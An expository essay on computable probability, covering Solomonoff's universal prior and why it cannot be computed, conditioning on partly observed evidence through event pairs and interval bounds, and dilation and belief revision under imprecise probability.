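A semimeasure is a function from finite strings to [0, 1] that satisfies this inequality for every x. *Universal Semimeasures* (Hay, 2007) also requires the empty string to have probability 1, while other authors allow it to have less. The difference between the two sides is the probability that the output is exactly x.

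In one of Hay's examples, a process prints 0 with probability 1/2, prints 1 with probability 1/4 and stops with probability 1/4 at each step. The output begins with 01 with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and it is exactly 01 with probability 1/32. If only infinite sequences are considered, the distribution appears to lose a quarter of its mass at every step. Hay proves that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one probability measure on the set of finite and infinite strings, with the missing mass on the finite strings.

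In the domain of finite and infinite strings, the strings that begin with x form the set ↟x. A semimeasure therefore gives the probabilities that a valuation assigns to these sets. One semimeasure lies below another in the stochastic order when it gives every string at most as much probability. Any two such sets are either disjoint or nested, so the probability of a finite union is a sum of the probabilities of disjoint sets. Lower bounds for single strings are therefore enough here, unlike in the safety-check example. The lower-semicomputable semimeasures that give the empty string probability 1 are exactly the computable valuations of total mass 1 on the domain of strings.

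### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for predicting sequences whose source is unknown. It treats the sequence as the output of a universal machine that runs on coin tosses. The machine is monotone, which means that it reads its input in order, writes its output in order and never erases a digit it has written. More input can only extend its output, so it computes a Scott-continuous function from strings to strings. The prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

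M(x) = the sum of 1/2^|p| over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Here |p| is the length of p, and p is minimal if no shorter initial segment of p already produces x.

For example, a machine might copy the rest of its input after reading 0, print zeros forever after reading 10, and print 01 and nothing more after reading 11. Its output begins with 01 with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 through copying and 1/4 through the code 11, so M(01) = 3/8. M(010) and M(011) are 1/16 each, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that the output is exactly 01.

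A universal machine has a code for every monotone machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, explain that we can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 1/2^|p| whenever a program p finishes printing x. M is therefore a computable valuation. The choice of machine fixes M, so the lower bounds rise through further computation, not through learning about the sequence.

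#### Dominance

M dominates every lower-semicomputable semimeasure ρ, meaning that M(x) ≥ cρ(x) for some constant c > 0 and every string x. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) proves Leonid Levin's theorem that every such ρ describes the output of some monotone machine fed with coin tosses. If the universal machine's code for that machine is k bits long, coin tosses produce the code with probability 1/2ᵏ, so c can be 1/2ᵏ. With a 20-bit code, M gives every string at least about a millionth of the probability that ρ gives it. If we measure error by −log₂ of the probability assigned to the observed string, M's error exceeds ρ's by at most 20 bits, however long the string.

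Dominance requires only that the scaled-down valuation cρ lie below M in the stochastic order; ρ itself need not. No valuation of total mass 1 could lie above every ρ, since one ρ assigns probability 1 to the output being all zeros and another assigns probability 1 to its being all ones.

The inequality M(x) ≥ cρ(x) also concerns only how the output begins, not whether it stops. Hay therefore defines a stronger kind of dominance, which requires the same inequality for the probability that the output is exactly x. M satisfies it because, with probability 1/2ᵏ, the universal machine behaves exactly like the machine for ρ. Ordinary dominance does not guarantee the stronger kind. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes a semimeasure that dominates all the others but gives probability 1/2 to each first digit. It therefore gives probability 0 to an empty output, although some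 machines never print anything.

The constant c depends on the universal machine, and a badly chosen machine may give a very long code to a simple rule. Averaging over machines does not remove this choice, because Young proves that a weighted mixture of the priors of all universal machines is also the prior of some universal machine. Sterkenburg proves that tosses of a biased coin, with suitable universal machines, produce the same collection of priors as tosses of a fair coin. This weakens the argument that the prior is justified because it treats all input digits as equally likely.

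#### Why M is not computable

Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that no program can compute M. Suppose one could. Since M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x), at least one of the two extensions of x has at most half the probability of x. A program could therefore always find an extension with less than two thirds of that probability. Repeating this step builds an infinite sequence whose first n digits have probability below (2/3)ⁿ under M. But the sequence is computable, so some lower-semicomputable ρ gives it probability 1. By dominance, M must then give all of the sequence's initial segments at least some fixed positive probability, which contradicts the (2/3)ⁿ bound.

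### Normalising the prior

A reasoner who is sure her sequence never ends may want to remove the mass on finite outputs. Solomonoff's normalisation gives the empty string probability 1 and divides the probability of each string x between x0 and x1 in the ratio M(x0) : M(x1). The result, M_norm, is a probability distribution on infinite sequences. It gives every string at least as much probability as M does, so it also dominates every lower-semicomputable semimeasure.

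M_norm is above M in the stochastic order because normalising moves all the mass on finite strings to their infinite extensions. It is also maximal, unlike M. The added information comes from assuming that the sequence never ends, not from further computation.

However, M_norm is not lower semicomputable. If it were, it would also be computable, because its probabilities for the strings of each length add up to 1, so converging lower bounds would also give converging upper bounds. A program could then use M_norm to build the same kind of sequence as before, which would again contradict dominance.

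Normalising lower bounds for M can give estimates that fall as the bounds rise. Suppose a program has found lower bounds of 0.3 for M(0) and 0.1 for M(1). Normalising them gives 0.75 for the string 0. If the bound for M(1) later rises to 0.3, the normalised value falls to 0.5. These estimates converge to M_norm, but the program cannot compute how close they are. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which has a preliminary answer whenever we stop it.

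Another way to remove the lost mass is to count only the programs that print infinitely many digits. This gives the probability that the output begins with x and never ends. The property "never ends" is the intersection, over all n, of the open properties "has at least n digits", but it is not itself open. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, no program can produce guesses that converge to these probabilities for every string.

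### Other definitions of a computable distribution

Computable measure theory usually starts from distances instead of an information order. Hoyrup and Rojas consider complete metric spaces with a countable dense set of points whose distances from one another are computable, such as [0, 1] with its rational numbers. They approximate a distribution by putting rational masses on finitely many of these points. To measure the error, they use the Prokhorov distance between distributions μ and ν, which is the greatest lower bound of the numbers ε > 0 such that

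μ(A) ≤ ν(A^ε) + ε for every Borel set A,

where A^ε contains all points less than ε away from A. A distribution is computable in this sense if a program can print approximations that converge to it at a known rate.

These approximations, like the midpoints used earlier for the uniform distribution, need not lie below the distribution in the stochastic order, but we can still compute lower bounds from them because we know their error. For example, the distribution that puts mass 0.01 on the midpoint of each of 100 equal subintervals of [0, 1] has Prokhorov distance less than 0.01 from the uniform distribution. To bound the uniform probability of (0.3, 0.7), we first shrink the interval by 0.01 at each end. The smaller interval contains 38 of the midpoints, so the probability of (0.3, 0.7) is at least 0.38 − 0.01 = 0.37. The exact value is 0.4, and finer approximations give lower bounds that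 converge to it.

A program can also compute approximations from lower bounds. To confirm that a distribution is within ε of a given set of point masses, it needs to check only finitely many inequalities, each a lower bound on the probability of a finite union of open balls. It can then search for approximations with smaller and smaller errors. Hoyrup and Rojas conclude that a probability measure is computable in the metric sense exactly when a program can list the true lower bounds on the probabilities of these unions. On [0, 1], this agrees with the domain-theoretic definition, because ↟[a, b] contains the exact numbers strictly between a and b. *On computability and disintegration* (2015) states the same equivalence for open sets in general.

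Schröder and Simpson begin with how a program represents an object. An infinite word can name a real number, for example by listing narrower and narrower intervals around it. A probabilistic process generates such a word one symbol at a time, with probabilities that depend on the symbols so far. If the process produces a valid name with probability 1, it determines a distribution on the objects. For instance, tossing a fair coin for each binary digit generates the uniform distribution on [0, 1].

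Schröder and Simpson prove that every continuous valuation of total mass 1 comes from such a process if the space is a Polish space or a continuous domain with a countable basis. This can fail if the space lacks limits. For example, suppose the states are whole numbers, read as lower bounds on an unknown quantity. The nonempty open sets then have the form "at least n", and a continuous valuation can give each of them probability 1. A process would have to produce some whole number, but this valuation gives each whole number probability 0 of being the final bound. Adding the state ∞ solves the problem, because all the mass can then be assigned to it.

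Schröder's *Admissible Representations of Probability Measures* shows that on spaces with a countable base of open sets, programs can convert processes into lists of lower bounds and back. All three definitions therefore agree for probability measures on the complete metric spaces above. If there are no partial states, however, the stochastic order alone can give the wrong notion of approximation. Battenfeld and Simpson's *Two Probabilistic Powerdomains in Topological Domain Theory* (2006) considers distributions of total mass 1 on two answers without ⊥. No two of these distributions are comparable, so each one is isolated in the Scott topology, whereas the natural topology is that of the interval [0, 1].

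Solomonoff's prior M also comes from a process, in which the universal machine runs on coin tosses and at each step records either a new output digit or the symbol "wait". The record is an infinite word even if the output is finite, since it can end in endless waits. The machine reads at most n tosses in its first n steps, so a program can calculate the exact probability of every record of length n. M(x) is the probability that the infinite record begins with x once the waits are deleted. For every n, a program can compute the probability that x has appeared after n steps, but not how much probability later steps will add.

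## Conditioning on partly observed evidence

The probability of an event U given evidence O is P(U ∩ O)/P(O) when P(O) is positive. A program that can approximate both probabilities from below cannot always approximate their ratio from below, because a larger denominator makes the ratio smaller.

Suppose a device measures a quantity x, uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and runs a program that decides whether to sound an alarm. A reasoner who knows this wants the probability that x is above 0.8, given that the alarm sounds. She first proves that the program sounds the alarm whenever x is above 0.7. If she treats these values as all of O, the ratio is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. When she then proves that the alarm sounds whenever x is above 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, even though she has only gained information.

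The ratio can also rise. If she had first confirmed the alarm only for x between 0.5 and 0.9, the ratio would have started at 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and later risen to 0.4. As Di Gianantonio and Edalat point out, the ratio is therefore not monotone in O, so it cannot be a Scott-continuous function of O.

Predictions from Solomonoff's prior M have the same problem. After the digits x, the probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x), and a program can approximate both M(xy) and M(x) only from below. Estimates of the ratio can therefore fall as these lower bounds rise.

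Leike and Hutter prove that no other method of producing lower bounds would work. They use an infinite sequence in which every digit appears twice in a row, but M's probabilities for the second copies do not converge to 1. Suppose a program could approximate M's predictions from below. Then we could define a lower-semicomputable semimeasure ν that uses M's predictions for the first copies and gives each second copy probability 1. By dominance, M(x) ≥ cν(x) for some c > 0. But along this sequence, M(x)/ν(x) is the product of M's probabilities for the second copies. Infinitely many of these factors lie below some fixed number less than 1, so the product converges to 0, which contradicts the bound. As with M_norm, a program can print guesses that converge to the predictions, but not at any computable rate.

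### Measurements with exact values

M is not computable, but even computable distributions can have conditional probabilities that are not computable, as Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) prove in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*.

A program can compute a conditional probability to any accuracy when the evidence is one of a list of separate values, each with positive probability. It computes the probability of the event and the evidence together, then divides by the probability of the evidence. But an exact measurement of a continuous quantity X usually has probability 0, so the ratio is 0/0. The conditional probability is instead defined as a function of the measured value x, chosen so that it averages to the correct probability over every set of values. This leaves the function undetermined on sets of probability 0, so the most we can ask for is a program that works with probability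 1.

Some conditional probability functions are too irregular for any program to compute. Suppose we toss a fair coin. On heads, we choose X from the rational numbers between 0 and 1, giving each a positive probability. On tails, we choose X uniformly from [0, 1]. Given X, the probability of heads is 1 if X is rational and 0 if it is irrational. Every interval contains both kinds of number, so no finite approximation to X determines even an approximate answer.

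Conditioning is also discontinuous in the joint distribution. If the exact value X = x has probability 0 under a joint distribution of X and Y, we can move a millionth of the mass to X = x and distribute it over Y in any way. This hardly changes the joint distribution, but the distribution of Y given X = x is now the one we chose. A finite approximation to the joint distribution therefore determines nothing about the result of conditioning on one exact value.

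The main theorem of Ackerman and colleagues shows that conditioning can be uncomputable even for a single pair of computable variables whose conditional distribution is continuous with probability 1. The construction numbers all programs 0, 1, 2, … and picks program N at random, where N = n with probability 0.8/5ⁿ. It then generates the binary digits of a number X by fair coin tosses, except that if program N halts at step k, digit k is 0 with probability 2/3. Generating digit k only requires running program N for k steps, so a program can sample N and X together. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) writes the example in a probabilistic programming language.

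Reasoning backwards from X to N is much harder. The probability of N = n given X is proportional to 0.8/5ⁿ times a factor that depends on program n:

- 1 if it never halts;
- 4/3 if it halts at some step k and digit k of X is 0;
- 2/3 if it halts at some step k and digit k of X is 1.

Suppose we arrange the list so that program 0 obviously runs forever. Then, given X, the odds of N = 1 against N = 0 are 0.2 if program 1 never halts, and about 0.27 or 0.13 if it does. We could use a sufficiently accurate approximation to these odds to determine whether program 1 halts, and do the same for every other program. The answer would be the same for all X outside a set of probability 0. We could therefore try all sequences of digits in parallel and wait until sequences with total probability above 1/2 gave the same answer. That would solve the halting problem, so no program can compute the conditional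 distribution.

A reasoner who has seen only the first m digits of X can compute her posterior probabilities to any accuracy, because programs that run for more than m steps all have the factor 1 so far. As m grows, these probabilities converge to those given the whole of X, but not at any computable rate. For example, program 1 may halt at step one billion and move the odds from 0.2 to 0.27, and she could not predict this from the earlier digits.

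Ackerman and colleagues show that no program can compute the conditional probabilities, or even approximate them from one side, on any set of values of X with probability above 5/6, so the failure is not confined to rare values. A smoother version of the construction gives a conditional distribution that is continuous everywhere but still not computable.

Ackerman and colleagues prove that the conditional distribution becomes computable if the reasoner observes X with a suitable measurement error E added. The error must be independent of the other variables and have a bounded, computable density, such as a normal distribution with a known width. In their construction, a program that halts very late affects only a very late digit of X, and the error blurs that digit, so the program's halting hardly changes the posterior. Most scientific measurements have errors of this kind, which helps to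 explain why Bayesian methods so often work. Smaller errors give answers closer to the noncomputable one, but no program can calculate how small the error must be for a given accuracy.

### Evidence as an event pair

Di Gianantonio and Edalat avoid the falling ratio by keeping track of both sides of the evidence. They represent it by an event pair (O, O′), so O′ holds the cases known not to fit the evidence. Under a distribution σ, the conditional probability of an open set U is

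σ(U ∩ O)/(1 − σ(O′)).

The denominator is the probability of all cases not yet excluded. It falls as O′ grows, while the numerator rises as O grows, so better knowledge of the evidence can only raise the result. For the device with the alarm, where U is "x is above 0.8", the reasoner might progress as follows:

| Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | σ(U ∩ O)/σ(O) | σ(U ∩ O)/(1 − σ(O′)) |
|---|---|---|---|
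| x > 0.7 | x < 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| x > 0.5 | x < 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| x > 0.5 | x < 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The formula also describes rejection sampling, a familiar way of computing conditional probabilities. We draw a value of x and test it against the evidence. If the test places x in O, we return x. If it places x in O′, we reject x and draw again. If the test never finishes, we wait forever. The probability of returning a member of U after exactly n rejections is σ(O′)ⁿσ(U ∩ O), and summing over n gives the formula. In the first row of the table, the procedure returns a value with probability 0.3/0.7 (about 0.43). It never finishes with the remaining probability of about 0.57, which the conditional distribution assigns to ⊥.

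Goubault-Larrecq and colleagues had already derived the same expression in 2021 as the meaning of a rejection-sampling program. They also gave a version without the loop, which keeps the mass in O, deletes the rest and does not rescale. It assigns U the value σ(U ∩ O), and this value rises with O even if O′ is not tracked. The infra-Bayesian update also leaves out the rescaling. The total mass that remains is the probability of the evidence, so getting a conditional probability still requires dividing by it.

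#### What becomes computable

Di Gianantonio and Edalat prove that their conditional distribution is a Scott-continuous function of σ and the event pair. It is also computable if the domain and its collection of open sets both have suitable numbered bases. The interval domain meets this requirement, as do domains built from it by forming products and function spaces.

If σ(O) + σ(O′) = 1, the formula agrees with the ordinary ratio. Ackerman and colleagues also show that a program can condition in this case, when the event has positive probability and the program can decide with probability 1 whether it holds. Event pairs extend conditioning to evidence that remains partly undecided, although the result may leave some mass on ⊥.

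Event pairs do not allow conditioning on an exact value of a continuous quantity. No interval of positive width fits inside the evidence X = x, so O is empty. Rejection sampling then never accepts a sample, and the conditional distribution puts all of its mass on ⊥. In the halting example, the reasoner can condition on X lying in an arbitrarily short interval around x. But shortening the interval changes the evidence, because it shrinks O as well as enlarging O′. The results therefore need not form an increasing sequence. The theorem of Ackerman and colleagues still stands, because the event-pair definition gives no informative answer to the question they prove no program can answer.

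The formula has another drawback when applied to Solomonoff's prior. After a reasoner sees the digits x, let O be the set of outputs that begin with x, and O′ the set of outputs that conflict with x. The probability that y comes next is then M(xy)/(1 − σ(O′)), which a program can approximate from below. However, the denominator includes the probability that the output stopped partway through x, which the reasoner knows did not happen.

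The output of the three-code machine described earlier begins with 010 with probability 1/16 and stops at 01 with probability 1/4. If the reasoner has seen 010, the usual rule gives probability 1/2 that the next bit is 0, but the event-pair formula gives (1/32)/(5/16) = 1/10. This is a correct lower bound, but a poor prediction. The prediction gets worse on long, irregular sequences, because M(x) shrinks towards 0 while the probability of having stopped early does not. No program can confirm that an output has stopped, so the formula cannot remove that probability in advance.

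### Lower and upper bounds

A lower bound alone does not show how much higher the conditional probability could be. Edalat and colleagues add an upper bound by representing the hypothesis as an event pair (U, U′) too. The conditional probability becomes the interval

[σ(U ∩ O)/(1 − σ(O′)), 1 − σ(U′ ∩ O)/(1 − σ(O′))].

The upper end is 1 minus the probability that rejection sampling returns a case known not to satisfy the hypothesis. In the alarm example, U′ contains the values of x below 0.8, and the three rows of the table give [0.29, 0.86], [0.29, 0.57] and [0.4, 0.4]. Each interval lies inside the one before it.

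#### A faulty sensor

To illustrate the formula, Edalat and colleagues consider a sensor that measures a value x, uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. The sensor always reports "high" if x is above 0.6 and never does if x is between 0.1 and 0.6. If x is below 0.1, a fault makes the sensor's behaviour unknown. The hypothesis is that x is critical. Values from 0.8 to 0.85 are certainly critical, those below 0.7 or above 0.95 are certainly not, and the rest are uncertain.

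Suppose the sensor reports "high". The values known to rule this out have probability 0.5, so the denominator is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The values known to be critical and to produce the report have probability 0.05, so the lower end is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Those known to produce the report without being critical lie between 0.6 and 0.7 or above 0.95. They have probability 0.15, so the upper end is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An analyst who insisted on exact events might assume that the fault always produces "high" and that the critical range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. He would get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, a single figure that doesn't show that it depends on his assumptions.

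The interval [0.1, 0.7] is safe but wider than necessary. The conditional probability is largest if every doubtful value is critical, which gives critical values a total probability of 0.25, and the fault never produces "high", which gives the evidence a probability of 0.4. The maximum is therefore 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The minimum is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so only the upper bound can be tightened.

Rejection sampling explains the difference. If the sampler draws a value below 0.1, it may run forever without determining whether the sensor would report "high". The formula allows such a draw to be critical, although every value below 0.1 is known not to be. If an engineer establishes that the fault never produces "high", the formula gives [0.125, 0.625], and if she establishes that it always does, the formula gives [0.1, 0.5]. Neither interval contains 0.7.

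Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, give the tightest bounds for belief functions. They condition every probability distribution that is consistent with the belief function and take the lowest and highest results. For a hypothesis A and evidence B, they prove that the highest is

Pl(A ∩ B)/(Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(not-A ∩ B)).

For the sensor, Pl(A ∩ B) is 0.25 and Bel(not-A ∩ B) is 0.15, so the result is again 0.625. In terms of event pairs, the same upper bound is

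1 − σ(U′ ∩ O)/(σ(U′ ∩ O) + 1 − σ(U′ ∪ O′)).

This expression uses only the probabilities of open sets, and it can only fall as U′, O and O′ grow. Exchanging U and U′ in the fraction gives the tightest lower bound. The tighter interval is therefore also Scott-continuous, and a program that can list lower bounds on the probabilities of open sets can approximate it. The interval [0.1, 0.7] is loose because of the formula that produced it, not because the evidence is partly observed.

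Dempster's rule gives a different answer, [0.1, 0.5]. Fagin and Halpern explain that using the rule amounts to assuming that the evidence occurs whenever it can, which here means that the fault always produces "high". If the fault never produces "high" and all the doubtful values are critical, the correct value is 0.625, which is outside this interval.

#### Deriving the bounds

Edalat and colleagues also give rules for deriving bounds on conditional probabilities from bounds on ordinary ones. If a reasoner has confirmed that σ(U ∩ O) > 0.049 and σ(O′) > 0.49 for the sensor, one rule lets her conclude that the lower end of the interval is above 0.049/0.51, or about 0.096. If she has also confirmed that σ(U′ ∩ O) > 0.149, another rule lets her conclude that the upper end is below 1 − 0.149/0.51, or about 0.708.

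Their completeness theorem shows that the best bounds derivable in this way converge to the formula's two endpoints. For the sensor, she can get as close as she likes to 0.1 and 0.7 by improving her bounds on the three probabilities. The theorem does not guarantee that the formula gives the tightest interval, so it is consistent with the tighter upper bound of 0.625.

### Bayes' rule with intervals

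Evidence often comes with estimates of how likely it would be if a hypothesis were true or false. Bayes' rule combines these with the prior probability of the hypothesis. If the prior is x, and the evidence has probability y if the hypothesis is true and z if it is false, the posterior probability is

f(x, y, z) = xy/(xy + z(1 − x)).

Edalat and colleagues prove that f rises with x and y and falls with z. If each input is known only to lie in an interval, the posterior is therefore lowest when x and y are lowest and z is highest, and highest when x and y are highest and z is lowest.

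Their example is a medical test for a disease that affects between 1% and 5% of patients. The test detects between 85% and 95% of cases, and gives a false positive for between 1% and 10% of healthy patients. After a positive result, the lowest probability of disease is

0.01 × 0.85/(0.01 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.079,

and the highest is

0.05 × 0.95/(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.833.

The midpoints of the three ranges (3%, 90% and 5.5%) give an answer of 33.6%. A doctor who saw only this number would not know that the same ranges allow answers as low as 7.9% and as high as 83.3%. If the three inputs can vary independently, any narrower interval would exclude some possible answers.

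Uncertainty about the false-positive rate contributes most to the width. With the other two inputs at their midpoints, changing the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% raises the posterior from about 22% to 74%. Changing the prior from 1% to 5% raises it from 14% to 46%, while changing the detection rate from 85% to 95% raises it only from 32% to 35%. A better study of healthy patients would therefore reduce the width more than a better study of sick ones.

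A second completeness theorem covers this rule. Bounds on the three inputs are enough to derive bounds arbitrarily close to both ends of the posterior interval. As before, these are the ends that the formula gives.

These ends may not be the tightest when the three inputs come from the same partly specified events. For the faulty sensor, the prior probability that x is critical lies in [0.05, 0.25]. The interval formula puts the probability of "high" in [0.2, 1] if x is critical and in about [0.158, 0.474] if it is not. Bayes' rule then gives [0.022, 0.679], whereas conditioning directly gave [0.1, 0.7], and the exact range is [0.1, 0.625]. The two methods always agree when the probabilities are exact, but with intervals each can lose information that the other keeps, because Bayes' rule treats the three inputs as if they could vary separately. For example, the lowest posterior combines a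 prior of 0.05, which requires the smallest possible critical range, with a value of 0.2, which the formula gets by dividing by the size of the largest possible one. Both intervals are safe, so a reasoner can intersect them to get [0.1, 0.679].

Edalat and colleagues extend both rules to credal sets by taking the lowest lower end and the highest upper end over all the distributions in the set. For example, Nora might have a credal set with three forecasts at its corners and hear that the winning horse came from a particular stable. She knows that A belongs to that stable and C does not, but is unsure about B. The lower ends for "A won" under the three forecasts are 0.5/0.8, 0.2/0.7 and 0.3/0.5, the lowest of which is about 0.286. The upper end is 1, because A is the only horse she knows to fit the evidence. If she learns that B belongs to the stable too, the interval narrows to [0.286, 0.625].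 If she instead learns that B does not, A must have won, and the interval becomes [1, 1].

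## Whether learning moves beliefs upward

Conditioning is Scott-continuous when an event pair represents the evidence, and so is the map from credal sets to probability intervals. These results suggest a general account of learning, in which a reasoner's beliefs climb an information order as her evidence grows:

1. A state of belief is an element of an information order.
2. Evidence only accumulates, so a reasoner's successive bodies of evidence form an increasing chain.
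3. Belief is a Scott-continuous function of evidence.
4. Therefore her beliefs also form an increasing chain, and they converge to its supremum.

The conclusion follows from the premises because a Scott-continuous function preserves the order and the suprema of chains. The reasoner would never have to retract anything. Some learning works this way. When the engineer rules out chances of heads below 0.3 and above 0.6, the credal set shrinks, and more reports of the same kind can only shrink it further.

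### Credences that rise and fall

A curator gives credence 0.5 to the hypothesis that a painting is genuine. A laboratory finds the expected pigment, which is present in 80% of genuine works and 20% of forgeries, and her credence rises to 0.8. She then learns that the canvas is of a type found in 30% of genuine works and 80% of forgeries, and her credence falls to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.16) = 0.6.

These credences are exact, like those of the reasoner who tossed one of two biased coins. Exact credences are maximal, so none lies above another, and a monotone rule could never change one.

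Starting from an interval does not help much. Under a monotone rule, the curator's interval must always contain every credence she could later reach. If she can run any number of independent tests, favourable results could bring her credence arbitrarily close to 1, and unfavourable results could bring it arbitrarily close to 0. Her interval must therefore be [0, 1] before the first test, and it must still be [0, 1] after a thousand favourable results, because a long enough run of unfavourable ones could outweigh them. Abramsky explains monotonicity in similar terms, as the requirement that a decision made at one state of information be stable under every possible increase in information, which conclusions from statistical evidence rarely satisfy.

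The continuity theorem of Di Gianantonio and Edalat covers more precise descriptions of one piece of evidence, not the addition of new evidence such as the report on the canvas, so it does not show that learning moves beliefs upward. The medical test of Edalat and colleagues could therefore leave a wider interval than the prior one, even though the formula is continuous in its inputs.

The curator's record of evidence does rise, but her credence is not a monotone function of it. The rise therefore doesn't show that learning moves beliefs upward, because domains here describe the evidence and the calculations, not the change of belief. For a fixed record, the curator's calculation may ascend from the bound [0.5, 0.7] to [0.58, 0.62] and then to 0.6. Her change in credence from 0.8 to 0.6, however, is a step between the results of two separate calculations.

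Every update would again move upward if we paired each credence with its record and ordered the pairs by their records alone. But this would also be true for a curator who lowered her credence after each favourable result, so moving upward would no longer be a sign of learning well.

### Dilation

An exact credence moves sideways when it changes, but a probability interval can also move down, by widening. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, analyses dilation, in which a reasoner's interval for an event widens whatever the outcome of an observation.

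Suppose someone tosses a fair coin X and, independently, a coin Y whose chance of heads, b, could be anything from 0 to 1. The reasoner sees neither coin, and her probability that X landed heads is exactly 1/2. She then learns whether the coins match. For each b, both coins land heads with probability b/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − b)/2, so they match with probability 1/2. The probability that X landed heads is therefore (b/2)/(1/2) = b given a match and 1 − b given a mismatch. Since b could be anything from 0 to 1, her interval for X widens from [1/2, 1/2] to [0, 1] in both cases. She knows before she learns the answer that her belief will move from a maximal state to the bottom one.

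*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) presents a two-coin case of this kind and comments that the first belief seems too precise, or the second too imprecise, or both. Defenders of imprecise probability can reply that the interval for X is only part of the reasoner's state. Her credal set still contains one distribution for each b, so it has not grown. Once she knows that the coins match, either both landed heads or both landed tails. She knew nothing about b, Y's chance of heads, and a match with a fair coin is no evidence about it, because every b makes a match equally likely. If she kept probability 1/2 for X, she would have to adopt 1/2 for Y without any evidence for it.

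This is a good defence of the interval [0, 1], but it does not show that learning moves her beliefs upward. Before the comparison, every distribution in her credal set assigns probability 1/2 to a match. After she hears that there was a match, every distribution assigns it probability 1. The two sets have no member in common, so neither lies above the other.

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* instead adds confidences about the members of the credal set. Dilation can still occur at the lower levels, but the highest level yields first-order confidences that effectively do not dilate. Part of this solution rests on a conjecture. The simplest version weights all values of b equally, which gives X an average probability of 1/2 before and after the comparison. But a reasoner with grounds for such weights would not have needed a credal set.

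Dilation also affects choices. Suppose the reasoner will hear whether the coins match and then choose between 0.4 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 if X landed heads. Beforehand, she values the ticket at 0.5 and plans to take it. After either answer, the ticket's worst-case value is 0, so she takes the 0.4 instead. By her earlier beliefs, she would do better to choose without hearing the answer.

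The infra-Bayesian update removes this problem by adding the value of her plan in the case that did not happen. If the coins match and she keeps to the ticket, the two cases contribute b/2 and (1 − b)/2, which total 1/2 for every b. If she switches to the certain payment, the total is 0.2 + (1 − b)/2, which can be as low as 0.2. So she sticks to her plan and keeps the ticket, even though her interval for X changes.

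#### Why narrowing cannot be certain

Dilation is an extreme case, but conditioning can never guarantee an ascent that changes the interval. Suppose a reasoner has a compact credal set in which every distribution gives each outcome of an observation positive probability, and her interval for an event A is [l, u]. She conditions every distribution on the outcome she observes. Because the set is compact, some distribution p in it gives A probability u, which is a weighted average of the probabilities p gives A after each outcome. If every outcome left her interval inside [l, u], none of these probabilities could exceed u, so all of them would equal u. The same reasoning applies to l, so her interval would be exactly [l, u] after every outcome.

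So if she is certain that an observation will not move her interval for A sideways or down, the observation cannot move it at all. The engineer's report is an exception because, if he is reliable, the distributions it rules out give the report probability 0.

Other updating rules can guarantee a narrower interval. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that an imprecise model requires a choice of rule, and that this choice cannot be separated from an assumption about how the missing information arises. For the two coins, Dempster's rule starts with mass 1/2 on "X heads, Y unknown" and 1/2 on "X tails, Y unknown". A match turns these into "both heads" and "both tails", so X keeps probability 1/2 and does not dilate. But the interval for Y shrinks from [0, 1] to exactly 1/2, whether the coins match or not. The paper calls this contraction and considers it as unsettling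 as dilation. The reasoner's belief about Y is certain to rise in the information order, which is a reason to distrust the rule.

### Mistaken evidence

The premise that evidence only accumulates also has exceptions. Suppose a reasoner has read the digits 011 and then discovers that she misread the second one, which was 0. The correct string, 001, does not lie above 011, so she has to move down to their shared prefix, 0, before she can move up to 001.

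Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief change in 1985, known as AGM after their initials. In this theory, a state of belief is a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences, and larger sets carry more information and so lie higher in the order. Expansion adds a sentence and whatever then follows, so it moves up. Contraction removes a sentence and moves down. Revision adds a new sentence while keeping the set consistent. If the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, revision is the same as expansion. Otherwise the reasoner must first contract her beliefs to remove the conflict, and the result does not lie above her old state.

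How far down she has to move depends on the domain. Among strings, the highest state below both 011 and 001 is 0, so she also loses the third digit, even though it is 1 in both strings. In a domain of records that can have a blank at any position, she moves down only to "0, blank, 1".

Revision is also not monotone in the beliefs it starts from. Suppose Ana's two colleagues both believe she is at work, and the second also believes she can get there only by train. They hear that no trains are running. The first still believes she is at work. The second has to give up a belief and may well conclude that she is at home. If he does, he no longer believes she is at work, even though he began with all of the first colleague's beliefs and one more.

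The defender can again say that a different kind of record moves upward, in this case a log of events. The log records that the reasoner read the digit as 1 at noon and discovered a mistake an hour later, and it only grows. But if any reading could be mistaken, no finite log is enough to determine even whether the sequence contains a 1, unless the reasoner can assume some limit on her errors. She also needs enough memory to keep the whole log.

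#### Default rules on a domain

People often draw conclusions they expect to withdraw if they learn more. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, represents such conclusions with rules of the form "if x holds and y is consistent with everything believed, conclude z". For example, someone might assume that a museum is open on a weekday if nothing suggests otherwise. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) identifies the consistency condition as the source of non-monotonicity. Learning that the museum is closed for repairs blocks the rule and removes its conclusion.

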